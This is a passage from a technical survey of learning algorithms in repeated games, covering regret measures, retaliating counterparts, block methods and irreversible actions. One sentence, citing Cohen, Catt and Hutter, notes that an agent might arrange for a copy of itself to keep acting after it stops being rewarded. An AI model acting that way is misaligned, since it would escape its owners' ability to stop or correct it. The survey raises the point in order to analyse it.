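Suppose the true value of r is 1. The learner should then always play left, and the value of the game is 0. But Thompson sampling draws r = −1 in half of the rounds and then plays the equilibrium of that game, which mixes left and right evenly, so it plays right in a quarter of all rounds. An opponent that knows r plays down in every round, and the learner loses 1 each time it plays right, or about 250 over 1,000 rounds. Because the opponent never plays up, the learner never observes r and keeps losing at this rate.

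Thompson sampling fails in this game because it is sometimes pessimistic and guards against a danger that does not exist. K-learning, a second optimistic method that O'Donoghue and colleagues analysed, always plays left. It never learns r either, but this does not hurt its performance.

Testing an algorithm against a copy of itself can miss this weakness. In rock-paper-scissors with noisy payoffs, Thompson sampling did well in self-play but far worse against an opponent that knew the payoffs and in each round chose the best reply to Thompson sampling's move probabilities.

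*Optimistic Thompson Sampling for No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repaired the method by adding optimism. The paper showed that Thompson sampling also fails when combined with regret matching, a standard rule for adjusting probabilities. With a probability that does not shrink over time, the learner gets stuck on one move while the opponent keeps choosing the best reply to it. The optimistic version draws several samples for each payoff and keeps the highest. If the true payoff is at the middle of the learner's beliefs, one sample falls below it half the time, but the highest of eight falls below it only once in 256 cases. The number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves times the number of rounds.

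In tests on random games with 50 moves a side, against an opponent that always chose the best reply, the repaired method improved faster than upper-confidence methods and EXP3, a randomised rule described below. The proof, however, compares the learner with its best single move against a fixed sequence of opposing moves, so it leaves out any effect the learner has on the opponent's next moves.

### Seeing the opponent's moves

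All of these methods require the learner to see the opponent's moves, because otherwise it could not tell which entry of the table a payoff belongs to. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, cites a proof by Ito and colleagues that if a learner sees only its own payoffs, its shortfall must grow at least as fast as sqrt(T) in some games with only two moves per side.

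Zhang proves that a learner who sees the opponent's moves can keep the shortfall from growing faster than the square of ln T in any game with a finite payoff table. His algorithm stays near an estimated equilibrium and adjusts its probabilities after each opposing move. If the opponent favours some moves in a way that keeps hurting the learner's estimates, the adjustments turn that imbalance into extra payoff, which offsets the losses from the errors.

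The result concerns very long games. Like R-MAX, the algorithm assumes the highest possible payoff for every pair of moves until it has seen that pair a set number of times. With two moves per player and a planned length of 1,000 rounds, that number is about 2,200, so the algorithm would still be assuming the highest possible payoff for every pair when the game ended. The guarantee also contains a constant that depends on the payoff table and can be large.

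### Why a predictable rule loses

The upper-confidence rule for matrix games always builds the same optimistic table from the same data, but it draws its moves at random from the equilibrium of that table. UCB1 lacks this protection because it ignores the opponent's moves and never randomises, so anyone who knows its formula and the past payoffs can work out its next move.

In rock-paper-scissors, such an opponent beats UCB1 in every round. All three of UCB1's averages stay at 0, so its choice depends only on the bonus, which is largest for the move it has tried least. It cycles through rock, paper and scissors while the opponent plays paper, scissors and rock. After 1,000 rounds UCB1 has earned 0, whereas random play would have earned about 500.

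How much a player loses by being predictable depends on the game. Ito and colleagues measure learners against the most that a player can guarantee with a single fixed move. In rock-paper-scissors this is 0, half a point below the game's value. But if the game has an equilibrium in which neither side randomises, this amount equals the value, and a player loses nothing by being predictable. For such games, their Maximin-UCB, which plays the single safest move in the optimistic table, keeps the shortfall to the order of ln T when it can see the opponent's moves.

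EXP3, the standard method for payoffs that an adversary controls, avoids the problem by randomising. It keeps a running total for each move and plays moves with higher totals more often, with a small extra chance for every move. After playing a move, it divides the payoff by the probability of choosing that move and adds the result to the move's total. The payoff from a move chosen with probability one in ten is therefore multiplied by ten, which keeps the totals correct on average even though the learner sees only one payoff a round. Its external regret, which is how much less it earns than the best single move would have earned with the opponent's actual moves held fixed, is at most of order sqrt(kT ln k). Unlike the bound for the matrix rule, this bound does not depend on how many moves the opponent has.

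Randomising does not make an agent less provocative. With the settings that O'Donoghue and colleagues used, EXP3 would push with probability one half in the first round of the two-action example. The extra chance alone would produce about 36 pushes in 1,000 rounds.

EXP3 also learns a different strategy from the matrix rules. Against the opponent that favours scissors, it learns to play rock, while the upper-confidence rule for matrix games learns to play each move a third of the time. EXP3 earns more as long as the opponent stays weak, but it is vulnerable if the opponent changes.

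O'Donoghue and colleagues measured this trade-off in a game where the learner had ten moves and the opponent had five. The opponent switched to a new random strategy every 50 rounds. They also tested a "naive" upper-confidence rule that, like UCB1, ignored the opponent's moves.

| Method | Average payoff per round | Share of rounds with a negative expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Naive upper-confidence rule | 1.22 | 14.9% |
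| EXP3 | 1.07 | 9.9% |
| Upper-confidence rule for matrix games | 0.97 | 3.3% |
| K-learning | 0.90 | 0.9% |

The naive rule earned the most because this opponent was not trying to exploit it. A good average against such an opponent is therefore weak evidence that a method is safe against one that tries to exploit it.

### Exploring only what a rational opponent would allow

In games with many states, optimism again leads an algorithm to keep practising tasks that no sensible opponent would let it attempt, as in the previous section. Loftin and colleagues attribute this to how the algorithm models its opponent. They studied self-play, in which one program controls both players during training, and used Bai and Jin's Optimistic ULCB algorithm as their main example.

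Optimistic ULCB keeps an upper and a lower bound on the first player's payoff for every pair of moves. It computes an equilibrium in which the first player expects the upper bound and the second expects the negative of the lower bound. If payoffs run from −1 to 1, both players expect 1 from an untried pair, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. The two players therefore cooperate to reach unknown states, which real opponents would never do.

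Loftin and colleagues illustrate the mistake with a zero-sum variant of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the program has seen every outcome except mutual cooperation. It may try that next, on the optimistic assumption that each player would receive 1. But the first player would cooperate only if it received at least 0.5, which would leave the second player with −0.5 or less, so the second player would defect. No possible payoff makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, so the program could have ruled it out without trying it.

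They define an algorithm as strategically efficient if, at every point in training, each player's exploration strategy is an equilibrium strategy in at least one game that is still consistent with the data. The set of consistent games must also shrink as data come in, because otherwise almost any behaviour would qualify.

The Strategic ULCB algorithm is optimistic about payoffs but not about the opponent. For the first player, it treats the table of upper bounds as the payoffs of a zero-sum game and plays the strategy with the highest guaranteed payoff. It does the same for the second player with the lower bounds. It also keeps separate, cautious strategies for use after training, because it may solve the game without exploring all of it. Strategic Nash-Q applies the same idea without building a model of the game. The proof that Strategic ULCB is strategically efficient covers only deterministic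 games, though a bound on its total error holds more widely.

The main test used the decoy-task game, with one useful task and 10, 30 or 50 decoys that the opponent could veto. Each task was a grid of 20 by 20 squares in which the player had to move right 19 times in a row, which random moves would achieve about once in 500,000 attempts. The training that the optimistic algorithms needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of decoys. The strategic versions needed only slightly more training as decoys were added, and they learned faster with 50 decoys than the optimistic versions did with 10. They also had an advantage in randomly generated games that contained no deliberate decoys.

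Strategic ULCB thus accounts for the opponent's ability to block an outcome even when the opponent has never done so, which plain optimism cannot do. The agent can predict the block because, in a zero-sum game, whatever is good for the agent is bad for the opponent. With any other counterpart, the agent would need separate information about what the counterpart wants.

### Risking a fixed amount to exploit a weak opponent

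An agent that already knows an equilibrium strategy can limit its risk much further. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) studies symmetric zero-sum games, in which swapping the players swaps their payoffs. Equilibrium play never loses on average in these games, but it may win nothing from a weak opponent. A learning rule such as EXP3 exploits weak opponents but can lose an amount of order sqrt(T) over T rounds.

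The algorithm mixes a learning rule with equilibrium play, giving the learning rule a tiny weight at first. When the equilibrium strategy appears to be doing much worse than some fixed alternative, the algorithm doubles the learning rule's weight and restarts it, beginning a new phase. Relative to equilibrium play, the algorithm can lose at most 1 in the first phase, 2 in the second, 4 in the third, and so on. But a phase ends only after the algorithm has gained at least as much as it could have lost in that phase. By the fourth phase, in which it can lose 8, it has already gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. Its total expected loss is therefore never more than 1, however long the game lasts.

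Profits come slowly under the settings in the proof. In a 1,000-round game against the opponent that favours scissors, the algorithm would need about 1,400 rounds to reach the first doubling. It did better in tests on Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with three cards. Within 1,000 rounds it began to exploit two of three weak opponents almost as well as possible, and it avoided the early losses of an ordinary learning rule. The limit on losses holds against any opponent, but a profit is guaranteed only against opponents whose strategies do not respond to the learner.

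Müller and colleagues note that the same method works outside zero-sum games with any fallback strategy that plays every move with some minimum probability. "Always hold" does not qualify because it never plays push. They cite an earlier proof by Lattimore that no algorithm can keep its loss relative to a single fixed move constant while also learning to compete with all the others. Any fallback that qualifies must sometimes push, and a single push triggers the permanent punisher's retaliation.

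### When peace was worth keeping

Zero-sum methods can lead an agent to choose badly when its counterpart isn't a pure opponent. Assuming the worst makes an agent cautious against a real opponent, but in the two-action example it removes the agent's only reason to keep the peace. The agent expects 0.1 whether it holds or pushes, and since pushing gives a higher reward during peace, it may as well push.

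An agent could make this mistake and still meet the guarantees. Treated as a zero-sum game, the example has a value of 0.1 a round, or 100 over 1,000 rounds. An agent that pushes throughout against the permanent punisher collects 100.8, which beats the benchmark that both O'Donoghue and colleagues and Zhang use, but is 499.2 less than it would have earned by holding. External regret also omits this loss, because it treats the counterpart's hostility as fixed. Policy regret includes it, because it accounts for how the counterpart would have behaved had the agent held from the start.

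## Choosing a measure of loss that counts retaliation

An agent can ruin its relationship with a counterpart and still score almost perfectly on external regret, the usual measure of how well a program learns. The formulas show why. Let r_t(a_1, ..., a_t) be the payoff in round t after the agent has played actions a_1 to a_t. It depends on the whole list because the counterpart may have reacted to any action in it. Over T rounds,

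external regret = max_a Σ r_t(a_1, ..., a_(t−1), a) − Σ r_t(a_1, ..., a_t)

policy regret = max_a Σ r_t(a, ..., a) − Σ r_t(a_1, ..., a_t)

In both formulas, the last sum is what the agent earned, or its average total if it chooses at random. The first sum uses the agent's real history in external regret and a hypothetical one in policy regret.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, defined policy regret because they found the older measure, external regret, hard to interpret. External regret compares the agent's loss with what it would have lost by playing other actions while the counterpart kept reacting to the actions the agent really played, which could not happen.

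### One game under both measures

Suppose the agent holds in round 1 and pushes in round 2 against the permanent punisher. It earns 0.6 in round 1, 0.9 in round 2, and 0.1 in each of the remaining 998 rounds no matter what it does, for a total of 101.3.

External regret keeps the counterpart's moods as they were, peaceful in rounds 1 and 2 and hostile afterwards. Under those moods, always pushing would have earned 101.6 and always holding 101.0. The agent earned 101.3, so its external regret is 0.3. For policy regret, the counterpart would have stayed peaceful if the agent had always held, and the agent would have earned 600, so its policy regret is 498.7.

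The 0.3 comes entirely from round 1, when the agent held but could have had 0.9 by pushing. External regret therefore counts only one mistake, which is not pushing sooner. It is much higher for an agent that never pushes.

| Play against the permanent punisher | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold throughout | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| Hold in round 1, push in round 2, then anything | 101.3 | 0.3 | 498.7 |
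| Push throughout | 100.8 | 0 | 499.2 |

The two measures rank these agents in opposite orders. Against both the five-round and the permanent punisher, external regret is 0.3 times the number of peaceful rounds in which the agent held. An agent can therefore lower it by reducing the number of peaceful rounds. UCB1 happens to do this against the five-round punisher, where its frequent pushing keeps its external regret at 0.3.

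Arora and colleagues describe the same loophole in general terms. If some action always makes the counterpart respond with the worst possible payoffs in the next round, an algorithm that keeps taking this action has almost no external regret, because every alternative looks equally bad by then.

Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that an agent sometimes cannot keep both external regret and policy regret low. In their example, if the agent's previous two actions were the same, it earns 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If they differed, it earns 0 whatever it does. Repeating one action forever earns the most in the long run, but the agent's external regret grows by 1/2 a round because switching would have earned more each time. An agent that alternates between actions has almost no external regret but earns almost nothing.

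The measures agree when the payoff in a round depends only on the action in that round. This is true of the yielding counterpart and the immediate punisher, so a designer who faces only such counterparts can use the guarantees for external regret unchanged.

### Why no learner is safe against every counterpart

Policy regret is the more sensible target, but no algorithm can keep it low against every counterpart. Arora and colleagues proved that for any learner, some counterpart makes policy regret grow in proportion to T.

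For the proof, take any action that the learner plays in round 1 with a probability p above zero. Every learner has at least one. Suppose the counterpart sets every payoff from round 2 onwards to 0 if the learner starts with that action, and to 1 otherwise. On average, the learner then loses p(T − 1) compared with an agent that plays another action throughout. Its external regret is zero, because changing its actions after round 1 would not have changed any payoff.

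A learner with two actions must start with one of them at least half the time, so it can lose half of all later payoffs.

The counterpart in this proof can punish the learner without being provoked. If the learner usually starts with hold, the counterpart punishes hold. Caution therefore does not protect the learner in general, and only knowledge of the counterpart helps. A designer who knows that only push causes offence, and that the offence is permanent, can program the agent to hold and have zero policy regret.

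Randomising doesn't solve the problem either, even with EXP3, an algorithm built for hostile environments. Arora and colleagues consider a counterpart that copies EXP3's calculations and makes the loss from each action equal to the probability that EXP3 gives it. EXP3 moves towards playing all actions equally often and keeps losing at a constant rate. An agent that always repeated one action would soon lose very little, because each loss would reduce the probability that the copied calculation gives that action, and so reduce the next loss.

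### Playing each action in blocks

The outlook is better if the counterpart forgets. Suppose its behaviour depends only on the agent's current action and the m actions before it. For the five-round punisher m is 5, and for the permanent punisher m has no limit. Arora and colleagues give a method that turns an algorithm with low external regret into one with low policy regret against any counterpart with a bounded memory:

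1. Divide the game into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m.
2. At the start of each block, let the algorithm choose one action, and play it for the whole block.
3. At the end, give the algorithm the block's average payoff as if it were the result of a single round.

After the first m rounds of a block, the counterpart remembers only the current action. It then behaves exactly as if the agent had played that action from the beginning, which is the comparison policy regret requires.

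If the original algorithm's external regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret of the block version is at most

τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The first term is the cost of learning, multiplied by τ because the agent plays every choice τ times. The second allows for m misleading rounds at the start of each of the T/τ blocks, and the third covers an incomplete block at the end. Longer blocks raise the first term and lower the second. For EXP3 with k actions, the best compromise has blocks of order T^(1/3) and a policy regret of at most about

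(m + 1)(7k ln k)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

External regret can grow as slowly as sqrt(T). With regret of order T^(2/3), a game must be eight times as long to halve the average regret per round, compared with four times for sqrt(T). In 2012, nobody knew whether a method could do better than T^(2/3). Dekel and others proved in 2014 that no bandit algorithm can do so in the worst case, a lower bound that Arora and colleagues cite in their 2018 paper.

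UCB1 failed against the five-round punisher because the delayed punishment counted against hold as much as against push. Blocks solve this problem. With blocks of 50 rounds, the averages are as follows.

| Block | Payoffs | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Push, starting in peace | 0.9 once, 0.1 for 49 rounds | 0.116 |
| Push, after another push block | 0.1 for 50 rounds | 0.1 |
| Hold, after a push block | 0.1 for 5 rounds, 0.6 for 45 | 0.55 |
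| Hold, after another hold block | 0.6 for 50 rounds | 0.6 |

Hold now looks far better than push, even when punishment for an earlier push lowers hold's payoff. If UCB1 chooses one action for each block and treats the block as a single round, it picks push in five of the 20 blocks and earns 466.5, compared with 101.3 when it chose round by round.

The drawback is that each trial of push takes up a whole block. The first push sets off the hostility, and the other 49 keep it going. A trial adds 26.7 to the loss, counting the five hostile rounds at the start of the next block, whereas a single push followed by holding adds 2.2. The method halves the number of pushes, from 502 to 250, but that may still be far too many if each one harms someone.

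A designer who knows m can do better by leaving the first m rounds of each block out of the average. Blocks of six rounds are then enough against the five-round punisher. Only the sixth round counts, and its reward is always 0.6 for hold and 0.1 for push, as it would be against the immediate punisher. UCB1 makes 108 pushes in 18 blocks and earns about 515. Using such short blocks depends on knowing m exactly. If the hostility lasted six rounds, the sixth round of a hold block after a push block would be hostile too, and hold's average would again include the punishment for pushing.

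The theorem guarantees much less than these totals show. For EXP3 with blocks of 50 rounds in a 1,000-round game, its bound is about 847, but no agent's policy regret can exceed 499.2 here. For a game of this size, the general formula gives blocks of 4.7 rounds, which are shorter than the counterpart's memory, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. In a game of a million rounds, blocks of about 218 rounds would lower the bound to 0.07 per round. The guarantee is therefore useful in long interactions, such as automated bidding, but of little use to an agent that meets its counterpart a few hundred times.

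Blocks only postpone the damage against the permanent punisher. An agent that starts with a block of 50 holds and then tries a block of pushes earns 125.8, which is 24.5 more than it earned by pushing in round 2. The whole difference comes from the extra holds before the first push. From then on, every block averages 0.1.

### Is it enough that the counterpart forgives?

The block method needs a counterpart that forgives within a known time, or at least in less time than a block lasts. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, ask how far this requirement can be relaxed. They study an agent that must cooperate with a partner in a game that never ends, knowing the payoffs but not the partner's strategy. Their measure, adaptive regret, is a long-run version of policy regret. It is the average payoff per round that the agent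 would have earned with the best fixed strategy, minus the average it actually earns.

The argument begins with two possible partners, both of which play grim trigger. The first cooperates as long as the agent plays action 1, but switches permanently to a safe option if the agent plays action 2. The second does the reverse. Successful cooperation yields 2 a round and the safe option yields 1. Since the agent doesn't know which partner it has, its first move may end cooperation. The best it can do is toss a coin, which gives it an average of 1.5 a round with either partner, and so a regret of 0.5 a round.

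The two-action example poses a similar dilemma, except that the agent can delay its decision. The agent faces either the yielding counterpart or the permanent punisher. If the counterpart would have yielded, the agent loses 0.3 for each round it holds. If the counterpart punishes, the agent loses 0.5 in every round after its first push. An agent that holds for 624 rounds and then pushes has a policy regret of 187.2 in both cases, and no strategy can guarantee less. In longer games, policy regret stays near 0.19 a round. Knowing that the counterpart is one of two types is therefore not enough for learning to succeed if the agent can tell them apart only by making a move that one of them punishes permanently.

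Having shown that unforgiving partners make the task impossible, Loftin and Oliehoek turn to partners that do forgive, and distinguish two degrees of forgiveness.

A *flexible* partner forgives within a fixed time. Whatever the agent did before, if it now plays a fixed strategy for s rounds, its average payoff is expected to lie within c/s^r of that strategy's long-run value, for some constants c and r with r above 1/4. The five-round punisher easily meets this condition, because holding for s rounds gives an average payoff at most 2.5/s below 0.6, whatever the history. Algorithms that try each strategy for increasingly long periods can reach zero adaptive regret with flexible partners.

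An *open-ended* partner also forgives everything, but it can take arbitrarily long. If the agent commits to a fixed strategy forever, its long-run average will be the same whatever came before.

The difference matters because ordinary learners can be open-ended without being flexible. In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules in game theory, a player chooses the best reply to the frequencies of the other side's past moves. If such a partner has seen the agent choose action 1 a thousand times, the agent must choose action 2 more than a thousand times before the partner adjusts. A trial of any fixed length will therefore fail once the shared history is long enough, even though the partner would gain from cooperating and is not punishing the agent.

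Loftin and Oliehoek proved that no learning algorithm can handle all open-ended partners. Take a game in which each side chooses one of N actions, with N at least 3, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. For every algorithm there is an open-ended partner that gives it an adaptive regret of at least

½ [(N − 2)/N − δ]²

where δ can be as small as one likes. This is about 0.06 a round for three actions and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

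The proof constructs a partner that knows the agent's algorithm. If the algorithm eventually settles on one action, the partner plays at random until the agent has probably settled, and after that would match only the action the agent was least likely to settle on. If the algorithm never stops switching, the partner plays at random for as long as the agent is likely to stay with its current action, so the agent probably switches just before the matching would begin. An algorithm that might either settle or keep switching loses less, but some partner of one of these two kinds still defeats it.

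Optimistic rules fall on both sides of this division, since UCB1 never stops switching and R-MAX eventually settles. A better exploration bonus could not fix either behavior.

How worrying this is depends on how likely such a partner is. A collaborator would not naturally predict the agent's patience and always outlast it. Loftin and Oliehoek also point out that if the agent's algorithm might either settle or keep switching, there may be no computer program that can carry out the partner's strategy. It is still unknown whether a practical algorithm can succeed with every partner that a computer could run.

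They suggest assuming more about the partner's motives and less about its memory. One could assume, for instance, that a partner adopts a complicated strategy only if it expects to gain by it. A partner that shares the agent's goal and is sure the agent will play action 1 has no reason to prepare a grim trigger, since playing its own half of the task would earn it the same reward. But a rival that wants to deter provocation has a good reason to prepare such a trigger, so the assumption excludes grim triggers mainly where they were already unlikely.

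### Should a measure forgive what the counterpart does not?

Another response to unforgiving counterparts is to use a measure that doesn't penalize the agent for early mistakes. Loftin and Oliehoek define one such measure, open-ended regret. It compares the agent's long-run average payoff with the best average that any fixed strategy could still secure after a worst-case start. For each strategy, that start is one in which an adversary controls the agent for as many rounds as it likes and does as much lasting damage as possible.

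Against the permanent punisher, the adversary would push at once, and hold would then be worth 0.1. An agent that pushes in round 2 earns 0.1 a round in the long run, so its open-ended regret is zero. An agent that always holds has a regret of −0.5. The measure still ranks the two correctly, but both meet the usual standard of success, which is a regret of zero or less.

Such leniency can be reasonable when no algorithm could have avoided the first mistake without prior knowledge, because penalizing them all equally for it would not show which learns best afterwards. Strehl and Littman made a similar choice when they measured efficiency from the agent's current state. A lenient measure is also fair when the mistake has no lasting effect, as in a simulation the designer can restart.

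Neither reason applies once the agent is deployed. Its owner loses 0.5 a round whether or not the measure counts it. An owner choosing between an agent that learns by provoking and one that never provokes needs a measure that treats the difference as a loss. Ignorance of the counterpart is also a weak reason to use open-ended regret, because designers usually know something about the counterpart before the first round, even if only that price cuts tend to start price wars. Open-ended regret is useful for comparing learning algorithms in the laboratory. For deployment decisions, policy regret or total payoff is the right measure, because open-ended regret can be low even when the agent keeps losing to retaliation.

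Leniency doesn't even provide a general guarantee. The partners in the impossibility proof are open-ended, so they already forgive everything, and Loftin and Oliehoek show that the same lower bound holds for open-ended regret.

### When the counterpart is a learner too

Most of these negative results rely on a counterpart designed to cause the agent regret. In 2018, Arora and colleagues studied a counterpart that is a learner pursuing its own payoff. They found that the two measures no longer conflict if both sides use *stable* algorithms with low external regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the last few moves it has seen changes its probabilities only slightly, by a total that grows more slowly than T. EXP3 is stable, and so is multiplicative weights, a related algorithm for players who see the payoffs of all actions.

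This is because a stable counterpart hardly retaliates. It adjusts only a little after each round, so the agent's recent actions have little effect on how the counterpart treats it now. The five-round punisher is not stable, because it goes from full peace to full hostility after one push.

The 2018 paper also uses a narrower definition of policy regret, which replaces only the agent's last m actions and leaves the older history unchanged. This gives the same result as the full definition when the counterpart remembers m actions or fewer. When the counterpart remembers more, the narrower definition doesn't count the damage done by older actions. With m = 5, the agent that pushed in round 2 against the permanent punisher has a policy regret of 1.7 instead of 498.7. The meaning of a "no policy regret" claim therefore depends on how much of the history the comparison replaces.

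If both sides have low policy regret, their play settles into what Arora and colleagues call a policy equilibrium, in which neither side would gain by switching to a single fixed action, given how the other side would respond. Some policy equilibria are outcomes that learners with low external regret could never settle on, because a player would gain by deviating if the other side did not react.

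### Adding states

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, extend policy regret to games with states. The players meet in episodes of H steps, each episode begins in the same state, and the counterpart chooses its policy for an episode in the light of the learner's present and past policies. Having a bounded memory is no longer enough to make such a counterpart learnable. Nguyen-Tang and Arora find that three conditions together are sufficient:

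- The counterpart remembers only the learner's last m policies. Without this, policy regret can grow in proportion to T.
- It always responds to the same policies in the same way. Without this, the number of episodes that the learner needs can grow exponentially with H.
- It is *consistent*, which means that its behaviour in a given state and step depends only on what the learner's recent policies do in that state and step. Without this, the learner may have to try almost every policy. With two actions, five states and ten steps, there are about 10^15 of them.

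Under all three conditions, policy regret grows only as sqrt(T). This improves on the block method's T^(2/3) because the counterpart's way of responding cannot change over time.

Both algorithms are optimistic. They estimate how the counterpart responds and assume the most favourable response that fits the data. When m is above 1, the algorithm also uses the block method, playing each new policy for m − 1 episodes before it starts to record results. So optimism is compatible with low policy regret if the counterpart's reactions are short-lived and regular.

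Consistency is a strong requirement for a counterpart that retaliates. A government that answers a tariff on steel with a tariff on farm goods is not consistent, because its behaviour in one area depends on what the other side did in another. Restarting each episode in the original state also removes much of the danger, because only the counterpart's memory can carry damage into the next episode.

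### Comparing the agent with strategies that respond

Policy regret can be too low a standard because it compares the agent only with a single action played throughout. The counterpart in the escalation example tolerates four pushes in a row and retaliates after the fifth. With the payoffs of the two-action example, an agent that always holds earns 0.6 a round and has no policy regret, but an agent that repeated four pushes and one hold would average 0.84 a round.

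Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter measure, Repeated Policy Regret, in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. It compares the agent with strategies that may react to the history and change over time, and it lets all opponents respond to those strategies.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma illustrates the difference between external regret and Repeated Policy Regret. Mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and a player who defects while the other cooperates gets 1. Suppose both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. Over 1,000 rounds, each has an external regret of 400, because constant defection would have earned 1 every round if the other's moves had stayed the same. Each player's Repeated Policy Regret is only 0.4, the gain from defecting in the last round,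 when the other can no longer retaliate.

Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can keep this stricter regret from growing in proportion to T without three restrictions. Two of them concern the strategies in the comparison, which must not change too quickly or have a perfect memory. If either restriction is missing, the comparison can include a strategy that happens to guess a long series of coin tosses correctly, and no learner can match it.

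The remaining restriction is that the opponent must not perfectly remember even a short stretch of the game. The proof uses an opponent that looks back only one round. It reacts to the learner's first move, then copies its own previous move in every later round, so its reaction to the first move lasts forever.

The permanent punisher can work in the same way, using only the rule "be hostile if the agent pushed in the last round or if I was hostile in the last round". This rule looks back one round, but the 2012 theorem measures memory by how far back the agent's own actions can still matter, so the punisher's memory counts as unlimited. A designer who reads that a counterpart's program "uses only the last round" should check whether that includes the counterpart's own move.

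Liu and colleagues exclude such opponents by requiring that the influence of old events fade exponentially. If two histories have the same last L rounds, the probability of any move may differ between them by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), where γ is below 1. One of their algorithms requires γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. With L = 0, no history can then change the probability of any move by a factor of more than 8/7. An opponent that is hostile half the time could become hostile at most 57 per cent of the time, however much the agent provoked it. The five-round punisher, which the block method handles, violates this condition.

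A second algorithm allows stronger reactions, but it requires the opponent to have a bounded memory, change its strategy slowly, and play every move with at least a small probability after any history. A punisher could answer a push with hostility 95 per cent of the time, but it must keep some chance of returning to peace.

The experiments test whether the measure improves cooperation in a stag hunt, where hunting hares is safer but hunting the stag is better if the other player does too. If both players hunt the stag, each gets 1, and if both hunt hares, each gets 0.5. A player who hunts the stag alone gets 0.1, while the other gets 0.8. In 10,000 runs from random starting strategies, with memories of one to three rounds, both players minimised a simplified version of the regret that considers a change in only one round at a time. Liu and colleagues report that this led to the better outcome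 more often. Both players were copies of the same cooperative learner and neither set out to punish, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would fare against an opponent that does.

### Which guarantee fits which counterpart

To use these results, a designer first has to estimate how long the counterpart's reaction to one action can last, including any reaction it prolongs by repeating its own earlier moves. That length determines which measure of loss is meaningful and what any learning algorithm can guarantee.

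| What the designer can assume about the counterpart | Guarantee available | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Its response affects only the current round (yielding counterpart, immediate punisher) | External and policy regret are equal; order ln T with UCB1 if payoffs are fixed, sqrt(T) with EXP3 if they vary | None from retaliation |
| It reacts to the agent's last m actions only (five-round punisher) | Policy regret of order T^(2/3) with blocks longer than m | Each trial lasts a whole block; weak in short games |
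| The game has states, and the counterpart has a bounded memory, a fixed way of responding and consistent behaviour | Policy regret of order sqrt(T) | Excludes retaliation in a different state from the provocation |
| It is a stable learner with low external regret, and so is the agent | Both regrets grow more slowly than T | The counterpart hardly reacts to recent actions |
| It forgives everything within a fixed time (flexible) | Long-run average as good as the best fixed strategy | The agent must try each strategy for long periods |
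| It forgives everything eventually (open-ended) | None that covers all such counterparts | Trials of any length may be too short |
| It never forgives some action (permanent punisher) | None from learning alone; zero policy regret if the designer knows which action to rule out | Ruling out push costs 300 if the counterpart would have yielded |

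## Deciding which moves cannot be undone

A designer can protect an agent from a permanent punisher by ruling out the action that triggers the punishment, but must first identify that action. The designer has to check everything the agent could do for irreversible moves, after which nothing the agent does can restore the payoffs it could have had. A provocation can be irreversible because it permanently changes the counterpart's policy, destroys something of value, or removes the agent's ability to act.

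### Testing a list of actions

To tell whether a move would cause a lasting change in the counterpart's policy, the designer imagines that the agent makes the move once and then behaves as well as it can. The change is temporary if the counterpart would eventually treat the agent as it did before. The five-round punisher would do so, but the permanent punisher would not. The length of the game also matters. If the game lasts 1,000 rounds, a counterpart that forgives after 900 is little better than one that never forgives. The agent's peaceful record contains no evidence of whether the counterpart forgives, so the designer has to look at how it treated others who made the same move.

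To test whether a move destroyed something, the designer imagines that the counterpart forgives the agent at once. If the agent's payoffs still don't recover, it did. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state or if the available remedy is not enough. Compensation that covers half the loss therefore doesn't make a move reversible.

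To find out whether the agent could still act after a move, the designer compares the payoffs from the best and worst things it could do next. If they are the same, the agent's actions no longer matter. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) mentions this as one possible meaning of an agent's "destruction". The paper deliberately leaves the term undefined, partly because an agent might arrange for a copy of itself to carry on elsewhere after the original stops receiving rewards. A designer should therefore apply the test to everything that acts on the owner's behalf, including copies.

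An agent that sets prices for a firm might have the following actions on its list. The counterpart is a rival firm in the first two rows and the online marketplace in the last. A move counts as irreversible if it has a "no" in any column.

| Action | Would the counterpart ever treat the agent as before? | If it forgave at once, would payoffs recover? | Would the agent's later actions still matter? |
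|---|---|---|---|
| Cut prices for a week | Yes, if earlier price wars ended | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a secret recipe that both firms use | Unknown | No | Yes |
| Break a rule for which the marketplace closes accounts permanently | No | Yes | No |

The columns also show who could repair the damage. If only the counterpart's policy has changed, a mediator or a new owner might restore the relationship even though the agent cannot, whereas nobody can make a published recipe secret again.

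One move can fail several tests. For example, pushing against the permanent punisher ends the peace for good and also leaves the agent with no influence over its payoffs.

The designer has to test whether each action can be undone in each situation. In the earlier escalation example, the counterpart tolerated four pushes in a row and retaliated after the fifth, so a test of "push" in general would have given the wrong answer for one of the five. "Unknown" should stay on the list as a separate answer, because an optimistic rule will assume that an unknown move can be undone.

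### Why most guarantees assume a way back

Most guarantees for optimistic learning in problems with states assume that every move can be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes several forms of this assumption. The environment may be *communicating*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Or someone may periodically reset the agent to its starting state. A less obvious form is to measure regret only from the agent's current state, as Strehl and Littman did, so that past disasters don't count.

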